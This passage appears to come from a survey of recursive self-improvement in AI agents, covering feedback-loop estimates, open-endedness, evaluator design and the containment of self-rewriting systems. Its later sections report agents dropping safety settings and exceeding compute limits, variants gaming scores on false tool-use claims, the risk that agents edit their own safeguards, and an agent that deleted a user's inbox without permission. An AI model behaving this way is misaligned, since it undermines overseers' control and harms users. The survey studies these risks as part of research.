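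R can also rise above 1 and fall back. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, half of the potential gain survives at first, and that share rises as AI gets more capable, but progress gets harder as the field approaches the limit of its current methods. R starts at 0.75, reaches about 1.06 a fifth of the way to the limit, and falls back to about 0.75 by the halfway point. Even this weak, temporary amplification shortens the time to the halfway point from 24 years to about 13. The scenario isn't a forecast, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys but picked the other values, which no one has measured, to illustrate different regimes. A new method could move the limit and start another period of amplification.

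In this model, delay limits how fast gains can grow. If an improvement takes six months to produce better research, an R of 1.5 can multiply an extra gain by at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year, however many researchers and chips the laboratory adds. Two laboratories that learn from each other can also sustain a loop that neither could sustain alone. Suppose each turns one unit of its own progress into 0.6 units more, and gains another 0.5 from each unit of the other's. If both start with one unit, both gain 1.1 in the next cycle. Published scaffolds are one way for such gains to spread, so a measurement inside one company could miss part of the feedback.

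### An estimate for AI research as a whole

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to quantify the feedback loop. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the human workforce, training computation and other outside inputs stopped growing. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when training needs half as much computation to reach the same capability.

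Their threshold is also 1, but the outcomes on either side of it differ from those in the one-number model. If A grows at a rate proportional to Aʳ, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so progress slows but never reaches a ceiling. With r = 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and progress keeps accelerating for as long as r stays that high.

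Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition for acceleration to a product of three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another causes. The product has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last factor at 6.5 because the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 6.5 points each time training computation grew 2.7-fold. This assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. The middle factor then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

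Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is around 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is equivalent to 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

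The fourfold figure is probably too high, and faster individual work speeds up a whole laboratory by less. Both suggest a weaker loop. But an average over 16 points can hide a rise in the gain per point. If AI had made staff only 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16, the gain over the second eight would be about 16% per point, roughly at the threshold.

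The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The threshold moves back up if research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, which is quite likely because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These inputs could therefore easily be wrong by enough to reverse the conclusion that the loop is below the threshold.

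In a July note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the co-authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model.

The paper also explains how an acceleration could start and then level off. AI may improve only some parts of the training process, so the other parts limit the total gain, just as the work left to people limits a laboratory's. Or an algorithm may already be close to its natural limit. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so they think such "growth spurts" are likely. For the same reason, they think a rapid acceleration is more likely in the near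 term for narrow skills, such as optimising code against a test, than for the broader abilities that most of the economy depends on.

### Whether software alone could explode

Cunningham and colleagues describe current research, in which people still do much of the work. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a possible later stage, in which AI systems can handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing and refining the result. They ask whether such systems would set off runaway progress in software.

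The argument for an explosion is that better software also supplies more researchers. If an AI researcher needs half as much computation, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips. Forethought's paper on dynamics sets out a version of this model from later work by Davidson and colleagues, in which

r = 1 + λ − β.

Here λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. It is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

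If the number of researchers stayed fixed, the λ term would disappear and r would be below 1 for any positive β. This fits the historical record, since Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past software progress, including Eth and Davidson's, don't find self-sustaining acceleration without additional feedback. Full automation could supply that feedback, which is why Eth and Davidson treat automation as a possible turning point. But automation isn't enough by itself, since β could still be larger than λ. Good left this possibility out when he argued that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

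The model also assumes that extra researchers are useful without extra chips for their experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%.

Suppose a laboratory gets a hundred times as much AI labour but no more computation for experiments. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computation, output doesn't rise at all. If labour can fully replace experiments, and both contributed equally to begin with, output rises about fiftyfold. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the relative cost of labour and computation to estimate which case is closer to the truth. One of their two specifications implies that labour and computation can substitute for each other, but the other, which allows for experiments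 having to grow along with the largest models, implies that they can't.

The disagreement is over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, AI workers could get more out of each chip by designing better experiments. If an idea has to work at full scale before anyone can trust it, the number of chips determines how fast research progresses. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest experiments that randomly vary how much labour and computation research teams receive, or a cheaper survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

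Even with r above 1, each cycle of a real feedback loop takes time. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems that do research double computing speed in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Forethought's paper on dynamics shows that this is possible only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a successor always takes at least a week, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. Even so, a few dozen week-long cycles could change AI beyond recognition.

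### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". That puts k between 0.1 and 0.2, further from the threshold than the value of about 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, which would need to rise by a factor of only 1.7. In the one-number model, a k of 0.1 to 0.2 would speed up outside progress by 11% to 25%, and a k of 0.6 would make it 2.5 times as fast.

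Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons. He argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that the returns to research diminish, and that further acceleration would take exponentially more computation and money. He also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. METR's later assessment of Anthropic weakens that last point, but not the others. The article also describes a finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

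Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data. The gap between the two estimates, 0.2 and 0.6, is good evidence that it does. Both are below 1, but the inputs are so uncertain that this agreement shouldn't count for much.

### What self-rewriting agents could measure

Researchers can rerun a self-rewriting agent's development many times, which they can't do with a laboratory's history. They can start each run from the same agent, with the same budget, and change one thing. To estimate feedback strength, they could add a known improvement by hand, such as a better file editor, to half of the runs and track the gap between the two groups. If the gap widened each round, the added improvement would be producing further improvements. If it narrowed, the feedback would be below the threshold. This test comes close to Burtsev's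 definition of R and doesn't depend on interpreting a single rising curve.

The continued runs in *Hyperagents* were a rough version of this experiment, and an early lead shrank to three points. This suggests weak feedback, although a ceiling on the grading task would also have narrowed the gap. To rule that out, researchers would need tasks on which both groups still had plenty of room to improve.

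These experiments can also show how the parts of R behave on a small scale. About half of the edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run left a working agent, and this share is one component of operational closure. The resources needed for each further gain from a fixed starting point would show how quickly the search gets harder.

But none of these values can be applied to AI research as a whole. The scaffold is only one part of the software that could contribute to a feedback loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also counts training algorithms, which self-rewriting agents have not changed. An experiment with a frozen model can't measure how much capability a more efficient training method would add, a factor that Cunningham and colleagues set at 6.5. It also can't show whether a shortage of chips would hold research back, because testing a scaffold takes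 so little computation. Nor does it include the loops in which AI earns money that pays for more chips and data.

The two loops also run at very different speeds. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced nearly six agents a day, while a new base model takes months. A scaffold loop could go through hundreds of edits and level off before the next model arrived. It would then act as a multiplier on each new model, and the larger loop would accelerate only if that multiplier grew from one model to the next. To connect the two loops, researchers would also need to know how much of a laboratory's research spending goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that.

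## Whether the loop can get beyond a fixed benchmark

Once a self-rewriting agent solves every task on its benchmark, the outer loop can no longer detect improvements. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) gives an example from 123 rounds of an agent developing skills for a robot. When the existing skills already had the top score, the loop did not require new versions to improve on them. It then accepted about two dozen changes after testing them only on situations the agent had already seen.

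Jeff Clune and several other researchers think open-endedness is the way past this limit. They cite biological evolution and science as examples because neither has a final test and both build new things out of earlier ones.

### What open-endedness means

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from the point of view of an observer. A system is open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer. Suppose the observer has seen everything up to time t and tries to predict what the system will produce at a later time T. If ℓ(t, T) is the average error of that prediction, the two conditions are:

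- Novelty: for any t and T, there is a still later time T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any t′ between t and T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A system is open-ended if an observer who stops watching will always find some later output less predictable, while one who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because it shows nothing new once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

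AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as open-ended for human observers. It kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones, and people played better after studying them. Its goal was always to win, but it played against itself, so winning got harder as it improved. A fixed goal is therefore compatible with open-endedness. The obstacle for self-rewriting agents is a fixed list of tasks with a maximum score, such as the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, which don't get harder as the agents improve.

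Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, because nobody could efficiently collect in advance the data it would need to keep making discoveries. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar idea to the Darwin Gödel Machine, suggesting that the tasks evolve together with the agents so that improvement is no longer tied to one objective, "as in true open-ended processes". This wording implies that their present system isn't truly open-ended.

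### Open-ended search for a fixed score

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search is open-ended because its archive gives even mediocre agents a chance to become parents. But the outer loop still favours agents with high benchmark scores, and the researchers judge the run by the best score it reaches.

The archive helps the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine did poorly without one, and Zhang and colleagues found the same with hyperagents over five runs. The median score on paper review was 0.710 with an archive and 0.0 without one, while on robot rewards it was 0.372 with an archive and 0.116 without. The best runs without an archive reached 0.560 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards, so good results were possible but much less reliable.

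These controls remove both the archive of earlier agents and the preference for high scorers, because they build on the newest agent however badly it scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine variant that kept the archive but always chose the top scorer is a fairer test of open-ended search. It trailed the full system by eight to ten points.

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent is a more direct sign that keeping a lower-scoring agent can lead to higher scores later. Scores dipped at iterations 4 and 56, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both of those agents. However, a score near 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points, so a small dip might be a measurement error. The later gains were also on the same benchmark, so they don't show that the system can keep improving once that benchmark can no longer measure progress.

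Other researchers also use the word "open-ended" in this narrower sense. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one agent rewrites both itself and a second agent, which rewrites an optimisation program. The paper presents this as a route to never-ending innovation. But the program's score, in its basic form, is the share of the distance to a known best answer that the program covers, so it cannot exceed 1. The loop stops after 100 rounds and returns the top scorer.

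In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues kept the outer loop fixed in the main experiments, partly for stability and safety. They also ran a preliminary experiment in which the system could improve the parent-selection rule, and they consider such extensions feasible. Changing that rule would make the loop more self-referential, but agents would still be scored on the same benchmark. Low benchmark scores would expose a bad selection rule, but if an agent wrote a bad evaluator, it could give high scores to bad agents, and nothing else in the loop would reveal the mistake.

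### Gains on other benchmarks

A search for higher scores on a fixed benchmark can still find improvements that are useful elsewhere, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer between SWE-bench and Polyglot showed. Zhang and colleagues also ran a search that used only Polyglot's Python tasks. Its best agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the full search, but worse on other languages. It still beat both the first agent and Aider on those languages.

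A comparison from November 2026 is less favourable. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel methods with newer models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. They then tested the resulting agents on two other benchmarks. The table includes their own method, ELITE, which received no task results during its run.

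| Model | Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| | Darwin | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| | Huxley-Gödel | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| | ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | First agent | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| | Darwin | 50.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| | Huxley-Gödel | 48.3% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
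| | ELITE | 45.6% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

With DeepSeek, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it used for its search, and lost about one point on each of the others. This looks like overfitting, which can't fully explain a gain this large because ELITE gained almost as much on SWE-bench Pro without access to any results. A better scaffold may help more on SWE-bench Pro's tasks than on those in the other benchmarks.

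The transfer results are also noisy. The single-run scores on the two outside benchmarks are all multiples of 2%, so each benchmark probably had 50 tasks. At that size, a score of 64% has a standard error of almost seven points. With Qwen, the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel figures come from one run each. Still, the early transfer results now look less general than they did. One possible reason is that the first agent's crude tools limited the 2024 model on every benchmark, so fixing them helped everywhere, whereas they limit a newer model less.

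### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers how far an agent could improve in a closed system, with no information from outside. An observer judges the agent's performance but can't pass that judgement into the system. The agent has to learn from internal substitutes, such as a reward function or a model acting as a critic. Schaul argues that it can master any skill if three conditions hold:

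- The feedback is informative and stays aligned with what the observer wants.
- The agent's experience covers a broad enough range.
- The agent has enough capacity and computing resources.

Feedback is the hardest condition to maintain. An agent can use feedback to correct its behaviour, but not to correct errors in that same feedback. If the critic providing it is flawed, further learning may only make the agent better at exploiting the flaw. In Schaul's view, a system without any feedback is only modifying itself, not improving.

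Self-rewriting agents don't operate in a closed system, because people wrote the tests that score them. Those tests give the agents fairly reliable feedback on a narrow range of experience. New tasks would broaden that range and a better evaluator would improve the feedback, but neither would raise the capacity of the frozen base model.

### Generating new tasks

Hughes and colleagues suggest that a system should keep generating tasks that are difficult for its agent but still learnable. Two earlier systems did this, but both have limits. AdA trains an agent in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks and picks those the agent can learn most from. New abilities began to level off after about a month of training. POET evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them, and sometimes moves an agent to a different course. Its agents eventually solved courses that direct training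 could not solve, but progress has to stop once they can cross every course the program can generate.

With a task generator, the loop's progress is still limited by the range of tasks the generator can produce. That range could be very large for programming, since a language model can write a new problem and the tests for it. But the tests also have to be correct. Even SWE-bench Verified contains many faulty tests, although people checked it, and a loop that generated thousands of tasks would have no such check unless someone built one.

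*RSIFlow* (2026) takes the more modest step of dividing 3,000 existing tasks into five batches, so that each round of improvement uses tasks the system hasn't practised on. It reports results on a separate fixed set of 744. This makes it harder to overfit to particular tasks. But the tasks don't get harder as the agent improves, so the ceiling on improvement is unchanged.

Real events can supply both the tasks and the answers. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) studies self-improvement in forecasting, where an agent makes predictions, observes what happens and learns from the outcome. New questions arise every day, and an agent can't make a wrong forecast right by changing how it grades itself. The drawback is that outcomes can take months to arrive, whereas a coding agent can run a test suite in minutes. Skill at forecasting also isn't obviously skill at editing code, so such a loop would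 lose the link between task and self-improvement that the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on.

### Evolving the evaluator

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reports gains from letting evaluators improve along with the agents in three kinds of work, each with a different check from outside:

- In programming, an evolving code reviewer helped the system beat a version with a fixed evaluator on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark.
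- In olympiad mathematics, an evolving grader writes its own marking scheme, and the system compares its marks with those of human examiners. It beat fixed graders at a third of the search cost and guided the proof-writing agent to the best average score.
- In scientific writing, agents guided by evolved reviewers had acceptance rates 1.78 to 1.86 times as high as the baseline. A panel of AI agents decided which papers to accept.

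The mathematics result is the best evidence that an evaluator can improve while staying tied to an outside standard. The writing result is much weaker evidence, because AI reviewers shaped the papers and AI judges then assessed them. If the reviewers and judges favor the same style, acceptance can rise without the science improving.

When an evaluator changes, scores can rise because the agent improved or because the new evaluator gives higher scores for the same performance. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends saving earlier agents and scoring them again. Suppose the old evaluator gave the first agent 60 points and the new evaluator gives its successor 75. If the new evaluator gives the first agent 72, only three points of the 15-point increase reflect a better agent. The paper also recommends keeping a fixed reference that plays no part in choosing agents.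 That reference may eventually miss new kinds of failure, so researchers need to add new references and score some of the same agents on both old and new ones.

Fixed evaluators can also mislead a loop. For much of the robot experiment, the system treated an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the arm, which only roughly matched the arm's real reach. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* concludes that a strong optimiser "finds the evaluator's errors before it finds the task". This is a reason to let evaluators change, but someone or something still has to notice the error. In this case, the information needed to correct the sphere came from the physical arm.

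### ELITE

ELITE removes task scores from the loop altogether. Ren and colleagues, whose group includes Jürgen Schmidhuber, describe one generation as follows:

1. The base model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. It implements each one separately, starting from the same parent. Simple automatic checks discard children that don't compile, load or keep the required interfaces.
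3. The model compares the remaining children's code, looking for changes that complement, duplicate or conflict with one another, and for any that are unfinished or too complicated.
4. It writes a compatible selection of the changes into a single new agent.
5. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes a stricter set of checks, including a brief trial of its tools and main routine. Otherwise the parent stays.

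In one case, a child agent could read a command's complete output, another reported whether the command had succeeded, and the combined agent did both. No agent attempts a benchmark task until the run of ten generations is over. With DeepSeek, the run took an average of 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same study.

Without the automatic checks, the final agents scored worse than the first agent on all three benchmarks. Another variant ran each generation's seven children on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the highest scorer. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, about six points more than ELITE, but only 62.0% on Polyglot, about seven points less. This fits the idea that selecting agents by their score on a benchmark tunes them to that benchmark, although the variant had only one run.

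ELITE's gains may still be mostly easy ones. In one DeepSeek run that the researchers scored afterwards, the first accepted update raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and later updates added only five points in total. Six of the seven children in that first step scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, so almost any competent edit to this crude agent added about 20 points.

A separate run provides stronger evidence. It started from mini-SWE-agent, an established human-designed scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. The final agent also gained eight points on SWE-bench Verified and six on Polyglot. These gains can't be attributed to a crude starting agent, and the agents couldn't overfit to the results because they never had access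 to them. But this was a single run, and the gain on SWE-bench Pro amounts to seven more tasks out of 60.

These results are evidence against the bounded-search view's claim that the benchmark limits what the loop can find. The base model still limits the loop, and that limit may even become more important. ELITE decides which updates to keep based on the frozen model's judgment of good software, which is sometimes wrong. In the DeepSeek run, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score, and the loop had no way to detect this.

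*SelfSearch* (2026) also searches without a reward, but goes further by stating an open-ended goal. One of its prompts asks for an agent "with greater ability to improve agents, including itself", but this goal comes with no measure of success. Without a test such as improvement@k, which scores an agent by how much it improves other agents, neither the system nor an observer could measure its progress.

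### Who checks a system that sets its own goals

A system that chooses its own goals could report endless success by choosing easy ones. Hughes and colleagues guard against this in their definition by requiring the observer to set the measure of error in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore what the system produced and invent things that met the definition, and an agent that grades itself could do the same.

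Schaul gives an example of an agent that sets many of its own goals but can still be checked reliably. A mathematical agent tries to prove statements from a given list, and a proof checker verifies every proof. The agent may also invent and reuse smaller results, called lemmas, but it earns a reward only for proving statements on the original list, so trivial lemmas gain it nothing unless they help with those proofs. If the agent could add to the list, it could fill it with trivial statements and collect a reward for each. The score would then no longer measure anything useful, even though the proof checker would still verify every proof correctly.

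Zenil and colleagues accept the fixed rules of chess as an outside check on self-play, but they consider recursive self-improvement difficult when the evaluator also has to improve. Chen and colleagues rank feedback by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and observe that systems with more reliable feedback have shown stronger self-improvement. ELITE is a partial exception because it made large gains with little more than a model's reading of its own code. However, it had only ten generations, in a field where language models have already learned a great deal about good practice.

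The worry about losing the outside check therefore applies only to some designs. A score can be used to steer the search and to show people whether the search worked. ELITE's researchers used benchmarks only for the second purpose, testing the finished agents on ones that had no influence on the run. A public leaderboard provided a similar check in A-Evolve-Training by revealing that its internal test was misleading. People lose the check only if the system also controls the measure they rely on, or if no such measure exists.

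People are still needed when the two jobs are separated, because the outside measure also eventually stops detecting improvement. An agent that scores near 100% on every available test may still be improving, but nobody could show it until someone wrote a harder test. Schaul proposes giving agents many narrow games, each with a reliable score, and using another critic to decide which games are worth playing. An agent could eventually invent the games itself. He calls it an open question whether a measure such as the agent's learning speed would then be enough to keep its choice of games in line with what people want.

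## How the authors present the risks and contain the experiments

The outer loop usually runs a newly rewritten agent without anyone having read its code. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents can also run shell commands, so a bad edit could accidentally delete files or use up a budget. The papers on these two systems and on STOP all describe measures against such accidents and discuss what might go wrong with more capable versions.

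### Containment measures

The basic measure is a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Zhang and colleagues ran both the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-editing and its benchmark tests in sandboxes.

| Measure | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandbox in the scoring step | Sandboxes that can't change the host machine | Containers with a restricted workspace |
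| Limits | Time; number of model calls | Time and resources | Time, memory and computation |
| Network | Not specified in the main text | Limited access | No general external access |
| Record of changes | One current improver, no archive | Archive of code changes and scores | Logs of prompts, tool calls, code changes, failures and scores |
| Human oversight | Inspection of the plans in generated programs | Monitoring of scores and code changes | Oversight throughout, without details |
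| Tests kept out of the search | New puzzles of the same kind; five other tasks | The other benchmark | Separate test tasks |
| Release | Not specified in the main text | Code and logs, without parts that grant elevated system access | Code, prompts, agents and logs |

The isolation is probably incomplete. The agents rely on commercial models that run on other companies' computers, so the restriction that *Hyperagents* describes as "no general external network access" presumably still allows connections to those models.

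The time limit restricts a run more than the number of iterations does, because a hyperagent can call the model any number of times within one iteration until the time runs out. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that tracks its budget could run a whole evolutionary search inside a single iteration.

Sakana AI says the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-modifications took place "under human supervision", which meant that people watched the scores and reviewed the code changes, not that they approved each one. According to the paper, the system evaluates proposed changes without human intervention, and the future role of people is an open question. Supervision was manageable because the SWE-bench run produced fewer than six new agents a day, but a loop a hundred times faster would produce nearly 600.

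Zhang and colleagues also advise against using the agents in security-sensitive work or outside a sandbox, and they planned to release the code with sandboxing on by default.

Everything in the table comes from the researchers' own accounts, and the safety sections of the three papers cite no outside audit. The published records allow some independent checking. Other researchers have already reanalysed the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, but to study how well the agents edited code, not how well the containment worked. The code changes show what an agent wrote, but not whether the network restrictions held while it ran.

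### Why the researchers consider the work safe

In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues made the most modest safety argument. STOP leaves the language model unchanged, and they didn't believe its scaffolds were better than scaffolds written by experts, so they saw no new opportunity for misuse. They added that people can read scaffolds, which makes progress in scaffolds easier to inspect than progress in models. They also preferred to discover problems in simple experiments with GPT-4 before more powerful models caused them in real use.

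They found that under 1% of the generated programs dropped a safety setting. This happened more than twice as often with GPT-4 as with the weaker GPT-3.5, and a written warning made no clear difference. A low rate is less reassuring over many edits. If each edit independently had a 0.5% chance of dropping the setting, a run of 80 edits would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one such failure, and a run of 1,000 would almost certainly have one.

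Selection can make the problem worse. When Zelikman and colleagues stated limits on computation but didn't strictly enforce them, most programs stayed within them at first, but those that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected them. A search for high scores will tend to discard any rule that lowers the score unless something outside the search enforces it. Chen and colleagues describe a line of research that reaches the same conclusion about agents that can edit their own software. Such an agent can in principle change any safeguard that runs inside that software, so safeguards have to run where the agent can't change them.

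Zhang and colleagues say the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed within safe limits because the best current models are limited and because of measures such as sandboxing. They are confident that their work "was never unsafe", but say that scaled-up versions could be unsafe. They worry that an edit might raise the benchmark score while introducing a security flaw or an unwanted behaviour. If the benchmark doesn't measure such faults, the self-modification loop could amplify them over many generations while the code becomes harder for people to follow.

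The authors report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. They base this on monitoring performance and reviewing code changes, which provides weaker evidence than giving the first and last agents the same safety test would.

Zhang and colleagues describe similar precautions in *Hyperagents* but are less confident that these will keep working. They write that the safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems grow more capable, because such systems could change faster than people can audit them. They frame safety partly as a balance between the benefits of these systems and the trust people are willing to place in them. This is realistic, since nobody can guarantee safety, but it gives researchers little help in deciding when to stop. Some AI companies publish risk thresholds for that purpose, but the paper's safety discussion proposes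 none.

### Using self-improvement to make agents safer

Zhang and colleagues also argue that self-improvement could improve safety. If the score rewarded transparency, for example, the search might find better safeguards, just as it found a better file editor. They suggest building in written principles from the start, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow stated rules. They also suggest adding a part of the system that no agent can edit, which would evaluate the other parts and halt them if necessary.

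In a trial aimed at reducing false claims of tool use, some variants made fewer such claims, and Sakana AI calls the results encouraging. Other variants raised the score without fixing the problem, as the lineage record showed. Sakana AI says this was easy to detect, but that preventing such cheating needs more work.

The trial supports keeping a lineage, but the lineage helps only if someone examines it. The outer loop uses only the score, so a variant that cheats successfully looks like an excellent agent and is more likely to become a parent. Anyone who spots the cheating still has to remove the variant's descendants, which may have inherited the change.

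The loop handles faults that lower the score much better than faults that raise it. In *Hyperagents*, a check that one agent had written for itself flagged a paper reviewer that accepted nearly everything, and a correction raised the reviewer's accuracy from 49% to 63%. The search selects for higher scores, which favors corrections like this one but also favors keeping faults that raise the score.

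Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety of more powerful systems will depend increasingly on how well they are evaluated. They kept the final test tasks away from the agents, which prevents the answers from leaking but doesn't stop an agent from gaming the score used during the search. A low score on the withheld tasks can reveal the gaming afterwards, but only if those tasks don't share the weakness the agent exploited.

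### Whether safety can depend on weakness

If the experiments are safe because the limitations of current models keep the loop weak, that weakness also counts against them as evidence of recursive self-improvement. Any safeguard that depends on the loop's weakness will stop working if the loop gets much stronger as models improve. Proponents of the early-loop view therefore can't use the safety of today's experiments to reassure people about the powerful systems they expect.

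The best reply from those who hold the early-loop view is that the agents can be a real but weak first instance of recursive self-improvement, which is compatible with their being safe for now. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the safety will last, and they explicitly warn about larger versions. Zelikman and colleagues' argument is also a reason to do the experiments now, since researchers can study failures more safely while the agents are limited.

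This reply removes the contradiction, but an uneventful run with a 2024 model is weak evidence that the same precautions would contain a much better programmer. Human review is likely to fail first, because people can read only so much code. Time limits and sandboxes depend less directly on the agent's weakness, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in its sandbox. Researchers would have to test each precaution again with stronger models.

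On the bounded-search view, a simpler explanation for the lack of incidents is that the limits on the loop also limit the harm. But a bounded system can still do damage if it has access to something valuable. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites a report about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that had access to a user's email. To save space, the agent condensed its record of the conversation and lost an earlier instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The damage came from the agent's limited working memory. A less capable model might have made the same mistake, but a sandbox without access to the real inbox would have prevented the damage.

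### Creativity and control

Jeff Clune, who later helped design the Darwin Gödel Machine, co-wrote one of the earlier warnings about this kind of research. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can control an open-ended search without losing the creativity that makes it useful.

Their analysis separates what the designers want, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution, for instance, rewards survival and reproduction, but it produced people who pursue pleasure and use birth control. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the designers want capable agents that do no harm. The search rewards benchmark scores and favours parents with few children. What an agent pursues depends on its frozen model and its prompts, and the agent can rewrite the prompts. A mismatch can arise between the designers' aims and the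 search's rewards, or between those rewards and what the agents pursue, so a well-chosen benchmark wouldn't be enough to ensure good behaviour.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two imaginary societies. One lets scientists study and publish anything, so it innovates quickly but may also spread knowledge of new weapons. The other controls what scientists study and share, and progresses much more slowly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive involves a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. Keeping earlier agents, even mediocre ones, led to better results than always building on the latest one, but it gives people more lines of descent to monitor. The fixed outer loop adds control by restricting what the agents can change.

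Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether researchers can adequately control an open-ended search. A small change at the start can have large and unpredictable effects later, but the search may also have broad regularities that researchers could learn to use.

### Approving an agent that will change

Sheth and colleagues are more pessimistic, and want researchers to address the risks before developing and deploying these systems further. Their main argument is that a safety judgement about a changing system can expire. They define the estimated risk of a future product A, such as a new version of an agent, as

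Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

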